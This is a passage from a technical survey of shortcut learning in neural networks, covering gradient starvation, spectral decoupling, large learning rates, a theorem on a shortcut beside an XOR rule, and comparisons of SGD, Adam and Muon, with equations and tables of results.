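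Consider a hidden unit that responds to the common feature with strength $a$ and to the rare one with strength $b$, and has output weight $v$. An example with both features has margin $v(a+b)$, and one with only the common feature has margin $va$. With very small steps, the strengths grow at the rates

$$\dot a=\frac{p\,v}{1+e^{v(a+b)}}+\frac{(1-p)\,v}{1+e^{va}},\qquad \dot b=\frac{p\,v}{1+e^{v(a+b)}}.$$

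The rare feature grows only through examples that also contain the common one, which has already raised their margins. Therefore $\dot b\le p\,\dot a$ at all times. If $b$ starts no larger than $pa$, it stays that way, so an input with only the rare feature gets at most a fraction $p$ of the margin that the common feature gives.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues convert this into a limit on the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to the correct class. The table gives the limit for an input with only the rare feature, at the moment when the network reaches a given confidence on the common feature:

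| Share of examples with the rare feature | Limit at 99% confidence on the common feature | Limit at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

Nearly all of the drop to 72% confidence comes from the overlap between the two features rather than from the rarity of one. If the 10% of examples with the rare feature did not contain the common one, and the output weight stayed fixed, the network would have about 99.9% confidence on the rare feature when it reached 99.99% on the common one.

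The proof needs strong assumptions. Any two inputs of the same class must have a positive inner product, and inputs from different classes must not. At the start of training, each hidden unit must respond to only one class.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network to tell cats from dogs, after brightening every photograph of a dog and darkening every photograph of a cat. The network classified all the altered test photographs correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They attribute the failure to frequency, since brightness marks every altered picture while whiskers or a particular outline appear in only some. But brightness is also much easier to compute than the shape of an ear, so the experiment shows that a shortcut can displace the animals' features, but not that it does so because it is more frequent.

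### The theory for two coupled features

Pezeshki et al. developed the idea into a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*. The theory covers very wide networks in the kernel regime, where the output is linear in the parameters. Let $\theta$ be the change in the parameters since the start of training, and let row $i$ of the matrix $\Phi_0$ be the gradient of the output on example $i$ at the start. The outputs on the training set, measured from their starting values, are then $\hat y=\Phi_0\theta$. Multiplying each output by its label gives the margins, $m=Y\Phi_0\theta$, where $Y$ is the diagonal matrix of labels.

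The features come from the singular value decomposition of this label-weighted matrix:

$$Y\Phi_0=U\,S\,V^{\top}.$$

Feature $j$ is the $j$th column of $V$, a direction in parameter space. Its strength is the singular value $s_j$, and column $j$ of $U$ gives the amount of the feature in each example, with a positive sign where the feature favours the correct label. The network's response to the features is $z=U^{\top}m=SV^{\top}\theta$. An example's margin is therefore the sum of these responses, each weighted by the amount of that feature in the example.

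These features need not match the ones a person would list. For the inputs $(4y,y)$, every row of the label-weighted matrix is $(4,1)$. The decomposition has a single direction with nonzero strength, so under the theory, there is only one feature and no weaker one whose learning it could stop.

The loss is the logistic loss plus weight decay, a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ that gives the problem a finite optimum. To find that optimum, Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite the loss of each example as a maximum over a new variable $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

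$$\log(1+e^{-m})=\max_{\alpha}\,\big[H(\alpha)-\alpha m\big],\qquad H(\alpha)=-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha).$$

The maximum is at $\alpha=1/(1+e^{m})$, which is the example's gradient weight. For given values of $\alpha$, the best parameters are a weighted sum of the training examples, $\theta=\frac1\lambda(Y\Phi_0)^{\top}\alpha$. Substituting this leaves a problem in $\alpha$ alone, and gradient ascent on it follows

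$$\dot\alpha=\eta\Big(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\frac1\lambda\,US^2U^{\top}\alpha\Big).$$

The matrix $US^2U^{\top}$ is the neural tangent kernel with each entry multiplied by the signs of the two examples' labels. Its off-diagonal entries determine how learning from one example changes the margin of another. If the margin rises, the second example gets a smaller gradient weight and contributes less to what the network learns afterwards. At the optimum, the responses are $z^*=\frac1\lambda S^2U^{\top}\alpha^*$.

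By definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2, that is, if $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2)<0$. The theorem covers two features and two examples (or blocks of examples) with

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{1-\delta^2}&-\delta\\ \delta&\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first example consists mostly of feature 1. The second consists mostly of feature 2 but also contains an amount $\delta$ of feature 1. If $\delta$ is positive and small and $s_1>s_2$, feature 1 starves feature 2. The network learns feature 2 from the second example, but feature 1 partly classifies that example and so lowers its gradient weight.

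Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theorem with $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}=0.8$, $\delta=0.6$ and $s_2=2$, while $s_1$ rises from 2 to 6. Solving the equations with $\lambda=1$ shows the response to feature 1 rising from 1.46 to 3.62 and the response to feature 2 falling from 0.21 to 0.16. A ninefold increase in $s_1^2$ thus reduces the response to the weak feature by about a quarter. The theorem establishes the direction of this change but not its size, so it doesn't show that a network will ignore the weak feature.

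The theorem also covers only the end of training. The equation for $\alpha$ reaches the same end point as ordinary gradient descent but by a different path, so the theorem doesn't show how quickly either feature develops.

If $\delta$ is negative, feature 1 points to the wrong class on the second example, so strengthening feature 1 raises that example's gradient weight and increases the final response to feature 2. A shortcut therefore suppresses a core feature through the examples on which the two agree, while the minority group, on which they disagree, counteracts this suppression.

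### Penalising the outputs instead of the weights

The remedy in *Gradient Starvation*, called spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's raw outputs, or logits:

$$\sum_i\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat y\|^2.$$

The best parameters for given $\alpha$ now contain an extra factor $S^{-2}$, which cancels the strengths in the coupling term:

$$\frac1\lambda\,US^2S^{-2}U^{\top}\alpha=\frac1\lambda\,UU^{\top}\alpha=\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

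Each example's $\alpha$ then evolves independently of the others. In the two-example illustration, the ratio of the strong feature's response to the weak feature's stays at 7 to 1 for every $s_1$. Under weight decay, the ratio is also 7 to 1 when the strengths are equal, but rises to about 23 to 1 at $s_1=6$.

The cancellation is easier to see from the penalised loss. Since $\hat y_i^2=m_i^2$, each example's loss depends only on its own margin and is lowest at one value, about 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$. A network that can adjust each margin independently will bring them all to that value. But the penalty can't separate features that always occur together in the same proportions. On the inputs $(4y,y)$, every gradient still points along $(4,1)$, so the two features' contributions stay in a ratio of 16 to 1.

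Pezeshki and colleagues first tried the spectral decoupling penalty on two interleaved crescents of points in the plane. When a narrow straight gap separated the crescents, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary lay close to the data. Shifting the crescents slightly closed the gap, and the same network then learned a curved boundary from both coordinates. With the gap open, spectral decoupling produced the curved boundary, but weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser did not.

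The larger experiments all used networks outside the kernel regime:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small worst-case changes to the pixels | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, the same | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Colored MNIST, colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR images stayed the same or rose slightly. But Pezeshki and colleagues chose the penalty's strength based on average accuracy across clean and perturbed images, so the results on perturbed images don't come from an unseen test.

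In Colored MNIST, a network must judge whether a digit is below 5, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour matches the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. The penalised network's 68.4% is close to what the shapes allow, since an ordinary network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. The penalised network still used colour, however. On blank images that showed only a colour, the penalised and unpenalised networks both followed the colour and scored 9.4%, but the penalised one was much less confident. When a digit was also present, its shape usually outweighed the colour in the penalised network's predictions. Here too, the tuning used the test environment, and Pezeshki and colleagues warn that the result shows only that the penalty can control which features a network learns.

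The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. This version of the penalty pulls the outputs towards a target other than zero. It has four settings, two for each class, which were tuned for accuracy on the worst group.

A later comparison suggests a smaller gain. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, also tuned the learning rate and weight decay of the ordinary network. Spectral decoupling then raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The gains were still about 7 to 13 points when the tuning used no information about the groups. These averages come from only two runs each, but the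 penalty helped on all three data sets.

### Why the penalty works

Puli and colleagues accept the remedy but dispute the explanation. They construct linear data in which the core feature always equals the label. The shortcut agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples and is 10 times as large as the core feature, which makes it more *available*. The other 298 coordinates contain noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples fits all of them, but it gets less than 40% right on data where the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Training for 50,000 passes through the data doesn't help.

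Puli and colleagues attribute this to the maximum-margin bias. Because the shortcut is so large, a tiny weight on it gives the majority group a sufficient margin, and the classifier can then memorise the minority examples from their noise. They prove that if the minority is small enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough, using the shortcut and memorising the minority needs smaller weights than any classifier that relies mainly on the core feature. Training therefore favours this solution even in the limit of infinite training, so slow learning can't explain it.

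Spectral decoupling still works on these data, even though they violate the 2020 theory's assumption that each feature belongs almost entirely to its own example. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the way the penalty encourages equal margins. A classifier that uses the shortcut gives the majority group larger margins than the minority group, and the penalty discourages this difference. When there are fewer coordinates than examples, the only linear classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin uses the core feature alone.

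Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, work out which direction the weights take when the margins can't all be equal. For Gaussian data, a logit penalty moves a linear classifier from the maximum-margin direction to Fisher's linear discriminant, which makes the margins as tightly clustered as possible relative to their average. If the features are uncorrelated, each one gets a weight proportional to the mean of $y\,x_j$ divided by its variance. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut has mean 8 and variance 36, so its weight is 0.22. If the core feature had a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its weight would be 100. Even after multiplying the shortcut's weight by its size of 10, the core feature would contribute about 45 times as much to the output.

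The penalty rewards consistency, so it helps a core feature only if that feature is the more consistent one in training. On Colored MNIST, shape is less consistent than color, because the wrong labels make shape match the label only 75% of the time. Equal margins therefore can't explain the penalty's success there, and tuning on the test environment may have contributed a good deal.

Variation within groups can also preserve a shortcut under the penalty. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks on data that form clusters, where the examples that fit the shortcut make up the larger clusters. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, training with squared loss gives the direction of a cluster with share $\pi$ of the data a weight of size

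$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. With $\sigma=0.5$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 5% gets 0.17. With $\sigma=0.01$, both weights are nearly 1. Squared loss already aims for equal margins, so the imbalance can't come from a preference for large ones. Lim and colleagues conclude that maximising the margin is not the only major cause of shortcut learning, and that the shortcut can still dominate under spectral decoupling.

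### Large learning rates

Part of the gain on CelebA came from tuning the learning rate, the size of the gradient steps. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, studied its effect systematically. They trained most of their networks until they classified every training example correctly, then tested them on data where the shortcut carried no information. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable:

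| Data | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a long string of bits, with the parity of a short one as the shortcut | fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Colored MNIST with ten classes | fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST with ten classes | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Photographs joined to digits, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

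In the joined images, the photograph determines the label, and the digit disagrees with the label on 10% of the training examples. In Shah and colleagues' two-class version, the digit always agrees with the label, so a network can rely on the digit without misclassifying any training example.

Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to those disagreeing examples. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut, which gives the right answer on the majority and the wrong one on the minority. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on the minority. Suppose the minority is 2.5% of the data, as in their Colored MNIST, and the two groups have margins of equal size and opposite sign. The minority's share of the total gradient weight then rises from 6.5% at margins of $\pm1$ to 79% at $\pm5$, and the network receives large updates against the shortcut. With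 small steps, it can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

Two propositions make this precise for an idealised network. In the first, if the network predicts exactly as the shortcut does and all its outputs are scaled up by a factor $k$, the ratio of the minority's loss to the majority's grows like $k\,e^{ck}$ as $k$ grows, for some positive constant $c$. In the second, the network is assumed to be a sum of a core part, a shortcut part and a remainder. If the core part has already settled into a stable rule, the gradient on the shortcut part becomes exponentially larger than that on the core part.

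Neither proposition includes the learning rate. Its role rests on the separate observation that large steps make outputs grow quickly. The second proposition also assumes that the core part has already settled, so it can explain why a network abandons a shortcut but not how it learned the core feature. The supporting evidence is that, across training runs, a higher peak in the minority's share of the loss correlates strongly with better final accuracy without the shortcut.

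Puli and colleagues suggested that large learning rates work like a logit penalty, by keeping the margins of the two groups similar. In their CelebA runs, the network with the larger learning rate and weight decay had similar losses on both groups. Barsbey and colleagues found the reverse on Colored MNIST and on images of paired digits, where the ratio of the two groups' losses was closer to one at low learning rates. At least on those data, large learning rates seem to help by making the network's mistakes more extreme, whereas spectral decoupling keeps all its outputs small.

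## A linear shortcut beside an exclusive-or rule

Most shortcut analyses so far either treat the network as linear in its parameters, as the theory of gradient starvation does, or assume that it has already learned the core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar instead follow an ordinary two-layer ReLU network from its random starting weights to its final accuracy. Their core feature is an exclusive-or rule, which no linear classifier can express.

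### The data and the network

Each input has $d$ coordinates, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, $y=-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. The third coordinate is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, called the minority group, where it has the opposite sign. A smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger shortcut. The other $d-3$ coordinates are random noise.

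Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label alone, because half of the inputs with $x_1=1$ are positive and half are negative. The averages of $y\,x_1$ and $y\,x_2$ are both zero, while the average of $y\,x_3$ is $1-2\lambda$, or 0.8 for $\lambda=0.1$. A linear classifier can therefore use only the shortcut. A ReLU network needs just four hidden units to compute the rule exactly:

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)\big].$$

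The network's output is the average of $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ over its hidden units, and gradient descent trains both layers on the logistic loss. Each vector $w$ starts in a random direction with a small length $\theta$, and each output weight $a$ starts at $+\theta$ or $-\theta$. The linear classifiers of Puli and colleagues memorised the exceptions to the shortcut, but this network can't because every step uses a fresh batch of examples.

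### Why the shortcut starts ahead

Early in training, as with the slab data, the push on a unit's weights is $a$ times the average of $y\,x$, with inputs that leave the unit inactive counted as zero. Since the unit is active on about half of the inputs, its shortcut weight changes at a rate of about

$$a\big(\tfrac12-\lambda\big),$$

where one unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. This push does not depend on how large the shortcut weight already is.

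The rule gets no such push. Take a unit with a positive output weight, which can help with the rule by responding to the difference $x_1-x_2$. Inputs with $(x_1,x_2)=(1,-1)$ push its weights one way along that direction, and inputs with $(-1,1)$ push them the opposite way. Both kinds of input are positive and equally common, so the pushes cancel whenever the unit is active on both. What remains comes from inputs on which the other coordinates leave the unit so close to its threshold that $x_1$ and $x_2$ decide whether it is active. If $s$ is the length of the unit's weights in the direction of the rule, and $r$ is the contribution of all the other coordinates, then $s$ grows at the rate

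$$\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\,|a|\;\Pr\big(|r|\le\sqrt2\,s\big).$$

At a random start, $s$ is about $\theta/\sqrt d$ and $r$ is typically about $\theta$, so the probability is of order $1/\sqrt d$. With 100 coordinates, $\theta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the shortcut weight initially moves at 0.004 per unit of time and the rule's weight at about 0.0004. A similar cancellation limited learning of the 3-slab feature in Shah and colleagues' theorem.

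### Three phases of training

A unit can use the shortcut only if its shortcut weight has the same sign as its output weight $a$. At the start, the signs differ in about half of the units. Training always pushes the shortcut weight in the direction of $a$'s sign, so the mismatched weights soon change sign. In the example, a mismatched shortcut weight of typical size, 0.001, changes sign after a time of 0.25, which is five steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

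Once the signs agree, the output weight and the shortcut weight speed up each other's growth, so both grow exponentially. Nothing suppresses the rule's weight yet, and it can also grow exponentially, but it starts smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. This phase takes on the order of $\log\log d$ units of time. By its end, the units with positive output weights respond when $x_3=1$ and the others respond when $x_3=-1$, so the sign of the output equals $x_3$ on almost every input. The margin is about $w^2$ on majority examples and about $-w^2$ on minority examples, where $w$ is the typical size of a shortcut weight.

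The last phase takes up most of the training time. The shortcut weight now follows

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau}=w\,\big(1-\lambda-\psi(w^2)\big),\qquad \psi(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

At first $\psi(w^2)$ is close to one half and the growth is still exponential. As the margin increases, $\psi$ approaches 1 and the growth slows.

The shortcut suppresses learning of the rule in two ways. First, the majority examples, which make up nearly all of the data, have large margins and therefore small gradient weights. Second, the shortcut determines whether each unit is active on almost every input, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ rarely affect activation, and the gradient contributions along the rule's direction cancel almost completely. The theory of gradient starvation covers only the first effect because it assumes the kernel regime, in which a network keeps its initial activation pattern.

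### What the theorem guarantees

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, the shortcut wins completely. For suitable choices of width, learning rate, initial scale and batch size, and with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$, the trained network satisfies

$$\text{majority accuracy}\ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{minority accuracy}\le d^{-C},$$

where $C$ is a large constant. Majority accuracy thus tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Training takes on the order of $(\log d)/\eta$ steps, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are not too small.

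Margalit Glasgow had proved that the same kind of network learns the XOR rule from about $d$ examples, up to powers of $\log d$, when no shortcut is present. Even with that much data, the network in the theorem learns only the shortcut. If the initial weights are much smaller, the theorem shows that the network still fails to learn the rule with polynomially more data, although small initial weights make the rule slower to learn in any case.

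A shortage of minority examples can't explain the failure either. For instance, $\lambda=1/(\log d)^2$ satisfies the condition, and each batch of more than $d(\log d)^6$ examples then has more than $d(\log d)^4$ from the minority group. The limit on $\lambda$ matters only in the last phase. The shortcut weight keeps growing as long as $e^{-w^2}$ is larger than about $\lambda$, and the proof covers this growth until the margin reaches about $\log\log d$, where $e^{-w^2}$ is $1/\log d$.

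The theorem describes the network at one particular time, so it leaves open whether the network would learn the rule if training continued.

### When the minority share stays constant

If $\lambda$ does not shrink, the first two phases proceed as before, but the shortcut weight eventually stops growing. This happens when $\psi(w^2)=1-\lambda$, at a margin of

$$\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

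At that margin, the majority examples make up a share $1-\lambda$ of the data and each has gradient weight $\lambda$, while the minority examples make up a share $\lambda$ and each has weight $1-\lambda$. The two groups' gradients on the shortcut weight therefore cancel, and it stays where it is. Their gradients on the rule both strengthen it and add up to $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they simulated it with 100 coordinates and 10 hidden units. For large enough $\lambda$, the shortcut weights grew exponentially and then shrank, and several units learned the rule around step 500. Those units had small shortcut weights, and the units with large shortcut weights learned little of the rule. More units learned the rule when $\lambda$ was larger. In networks with 50 units, the minority margin eventually became positive, and the networks classified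 both groups perfectly without losing the shortcut.

To estimate how long this takes, they reduce the problem to a single representative unit that starts at the shortcut's equilibrium, with a small weight $s_0$ on the rule. That weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*,$$

and it overtakes the shortcut weight, $\sqrt{\gamma^*}$, at time

$$\tau^*=\frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0)}{R(\lambda)}.$$

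In this model the minority margin is proportional to the difference between the two weights, so the crossing is also the moment when the unit begins to classify minority examples correctly. With $s_0=0.001$, the formulas give:

| Minority share $\lambda$ | Equilibrium margin $\gamma^*$ | Growth rate $R$ | Crossing time $\tau^*$ | Steps at a learning rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.395 | 18.5 | about 370 |
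| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 | about 1,690 |

With a minority group one tenth the size, the crossing thus takes about 4.6 times as long to occur. The increase is less than tenfold because a stronger shortcut also gives the unit a larger output weight, which speeds up everything the unit learns. If the shortcut weight starts at 0.01, reaching the equilibrium adds roughly 11 or 12 units of time in both cases.

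The formula also suggests that the network in the theorem would eventually learn the rule, but long after the theorem's stopping time. The theorem covers on the order of $\log d$ units of time. If $s_0$ is about $\theta/\sqrt d$, the crossing takes longer than that by a factor of order $1/(\lambda\log(1/\lambda))$, which grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks.

The reduction leaves out the noise coordinates, the randomness of the batches and the interaction between units. It also ignores how the rule's growth changes the margins, which lowers the shortcut weight and slows the rule, though this matters only shortly before the crossing. A more serious gap is that the proof gives only an upper limit on how fast the rule's weight grows, and the reduction treats a version of that limit as the actual speed. The calculation therefore shows when the crossing would happen if the rule grew as fast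 as the limit allows, but it doesn't show that the crossing must happen.

The model also uses a single unit for both features, whereas the simulated networks split them between different units. This makes the formula fail for weak shortcuts. At $\lambda=0.4$ it gives a crossing time of about 33, longer than at $\lambda=0.1$. As $\lambda$ approaches one half, the predicted growth rate falls to zero, although the shortcut is then pure noise and real networks learn XOR without difficulty. The model ties the output weight to the shortcut weight, so when the shortcut is useless, the unit has no output weight and can't learn the rule.

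### More complex rules and shortcuts

In the XOR model, the shortcut has one coordinate and the rule has two. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had earlier varied the complexity of both. Their core feature and shortcut depend on separate sets of $\pm1$ coordinates, and each is either a parity or a staircase function. A *parity* is the product of all the coordinates in its set, so XOR is a parity of two, up to its sign. A *staircase* function is the sign of $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots$, which a network can learn one term at a time. A parity can't be learned in steps like this, because knowing all but one of its coordinates still gives only an even chance of guessing the label.

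They trained networks with 100 hidden units on fresh data and counted the epochs until the predictions matched the core feature on 97.5% of inputs for which the shortcut was uninformative. Simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations both delayed that point. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The strength of the correlation mattered little until the shortcut agreed with the label on about 80% of examples, and a lot beyond that. Given enough time and unlimited data, networks still learned the core feature perfectly when the agreement was 99%. With a fixed training set, the networks in many runs on parities had learned the core feature poorly by the end of training.

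Part of the delay comes from the sizes of the initial gradients. For a shortcut of $s$ coordinates and a core feature of $c$ coordinates among $n$ inputs, the initial gradient on the shortcut is larger than that on the core feature by a factor of order $n^{(c-s)/2}$, if the correlation is strong. The $\sqrt d$ head start in the XOR model fits this pattern, since the core feature there has one more coordinate than the shortcut.

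The rest of the delay comes after the network has learned the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues assume that one part of the network already uses the shortcut optimally, outputting $\gamma^*$ times the shortcut, and that the rest of the network still outputs nearly zero. They prove that the gradient on the core feature is then $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without a spurious correlation. (Here $\lambda$ is still the share of examples on which the shortcut disagrees with the label, although their paper uses it for the share on which the two agree.) The same factor follows from the balance of forces in the one-unit model, where the force on the rule is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ at equilibrium and one half when all margins are zero.

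The factor is 0.64 when the shortcut disagrees with the label on 20% of examples, 0.36 at 10% and 0.04 at 1%. It changes little while the correlation is weak but falls steeply once the correlation is strong, which fits the threshold in the experiments. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the threshold. Below a certain correlation, the core feature may have the larger initial gradient, and above it, what the shortcut units have learned is much harder for gradient descent to undo.

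### Why the shortcut remains

In these experiments, networks kept a strongly correlated shortcut even after learning the core feature. After long training, a classifier fitted to the last layer could still recover the shortcut, and the shortcut's weights stayed large even with a penalty on weight size. A shortcut that agreed with the label on only about 60% of examples faded as the core feature became dominant.

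The loss gives a reason to keep it. Suppose the output is $\gamma_c$ times the core feature plus $\gamma_s$ times the shortcut. The expected loss is then

$$(1-\lambda)\log\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\big)+\lambda\log\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\big).$$

For a fixed $\gamma_c$, the best $\gamma_s$ is always positive. It equals $\gamma^*$ when the core feature contributes nothing, and falls towards $\gamma^*/2$ as $\gamma_c$ grows. The limit is $\gamma^*/2$ because the derivative of this loss vanishes there, although Qiu and colleagues give the limit as zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best contribution of the shortcut falls from 2.2 towards 1.1. A network with $\gamma_c=5$ would classify every minority example correctly, but reversing the shortcut would still change its output.

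By the same calculation, the slowdown on the core feature eases as the network learns it. The slowdown factor rises from $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ to $2\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$, or from 0.36 to 0.6 for $\lambda=0.1$ and from 0.04 to 0.2 for $\lambda=0.01$.

### Separate subnetworks

The split between units in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations also appeared in the earlier experiments on parities and staircases. Almost all the units that learned the shortcut early stayed with it, and the core feature emerged in units whose shortcut weights had not spiked early. In a four-layer network, the core units of one layer drew mainly on the core units of the layer below, and the shortcut units drew mainly on that layer's shortcut units.

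Qiu and colleagues explain why a shortcut unit does not switch to the core feature. If its weights on the core coordinates add up to less than its smallest weight on a shortcut coordinate, the shortcut coordinates alone determine when it is active. Under their assumptions, the gradient on its core weights is then exactly zero, so the unit does not learn the core feature. A small network might have too few units left to learn that feature at all. The separation between shortcut units and core units also helps explain why retraining only the last layer can work, since it can shrink the output weights of the shortcut units.

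The evidence is weaker for photographs. Nobody can directly identify which units in an image network respond to the core feature, so Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer to predict either the core feature or the shortcut and counted the units that received substantial weights. On Waterbirds, 135 units received such weights for predicting the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 units in both groups. But the network had 1,622 active units before the refitting, and randomly selecting groups of 135 and 72 from them would also give an overlap of about 6. On CelebA, the overlap was 12 units, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The small overlaps are therefore consistent with separate subnetworks, but also with no particular organisation.

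### When the two features develop together

Several methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature. Just Train Twice, for example, stops training a first network early, treats the examples it misclassifies as a guess at the minority group, and gives them more weight when training a second network. In the XOR model, this can work only after the first two phases, because until then the mistakes may be unrelated to the shortcut.

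With parities of very different sizes, Qiu and colleagues found that the network clearly followed the shortcut early in training, and the methods they tested identified the minority group well. With staircases of 10 and 14 coordinates, the network learned both features at the same time. The overlap between the examples the methods selected and the true minority group (the number in both, divided by the number in either) stayed below one half at every stopping time. Training the second network on the best of these selections did not improve its accuracy on the worst group. The same happened with images in which a cat or a dog determined the label and a truck or a car served as the shortcut.

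### How the optimiser changes the outcome

All of this theory concerns gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it might help a feature whose gradient is small. Muon might too, because it boosts weak directions. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) gives evidence that Adam does help. On synthetic data made of Gaussian clusters, a two-layer ReLU network learned a straight boundary with gradient descent and a curved one, closer to the best possible, with Adam. Networks trained with Adam also generalised better on several data sets with spurious correlations.

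But learning the features more evenly can also do harm. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), images of digits contained an extra pixel that predicted the label only in training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) concentrated on the dominant feature, so it did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, but worse when the pixel was bright. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), Muon learns features side by side when its gradients are exact, but the noise from small batches makes it learn the dominant ones first, as gradient descent does.

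*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon on tasks with known rules. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 units and 3,124 inputs, most of them irrelevant, and were trained on 8,192 examples. In one task, the label is the majority vote of 17 signs, and a single stronger cue agrees with it in about 90% of training examples. Another task is close to the XOR model. Its label is the product of two signs, with one pair used in 60% of the examples, a second in 30% and a third in 10%. A cue agrees with this label in about 65% of training examples. In the test data for both tasks, the cue agreed with the label only about half the time.

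| Optimiser | Majority vote, cue right | Majority vote, cue wrong | Product of two signs, cue right | Product of two signs, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 98.2% | 35.7% | 90.0% | 81.7% |
| Adam | 96.2% | 38.3% | 81.7% | 72.3% |
| Muon | 99.0% | 24.7% | 90.2% | 83.4% |

All three optimisers relied on the cue in the majority vote but mostly not in the product task, even though the product is the rule with no linear signal. A likely reason is the strength of the cue. By the formula $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the cue's error rate, a cue that is wrong 35% of the time reduces the gradient on the core feature to 0.91 of its normal size, while one that is wrong 10% of the time reduces it to 0.36. The tasks also differ in how they spread the signal and how much noise they add, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. The 17 signs were learnable, since all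 three optimisers reached about 80% accuracy on the vote when trained without the cue.

Muon relied most on the cue in one task and least in the other, so an optimiser's reliance on shortcuts is not fixed. Its one large advantage was on the rarest pair of signs, where it scored 67.6%, against 55.6% for SGD and 56.0% for Adam. Zhang and Liu then repeated the training with the first-layer weights on the background noise frozen at their random starting values, so the noise still entered the network but the network could not adapt to it. Muon lost its lead, with scores rising to 84.4% for Muon, 84.9% for SGD and 88.6% for Adam.

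Freezing had a similar effect in a task without any shortcut. Twenty optimiser settings all stayed within 0.6 points of chance on the hardest half of the examples, but the three main optimisers scored between 68% and 71% when the weights on irrelevant inputs were frozen. Removing those inputs only after normal training left accuracy at chance. A network trained on a fixed set of examples can fit accidental patterns in the noise, which makes a rule harder to learn. The XOR theorem does not include this obstacle because every batch is new. But freezing applied to about 97% of the trainable weights, and Zhang and Liu did not test whether freezing as many weights elsewhere would help.

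They also trained smaller networks on parities alone, with noisy observations of each factor but no shortcut and no irrelevant inputs:

| Factors in the product | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| 9 | 92.0% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 99.8% |
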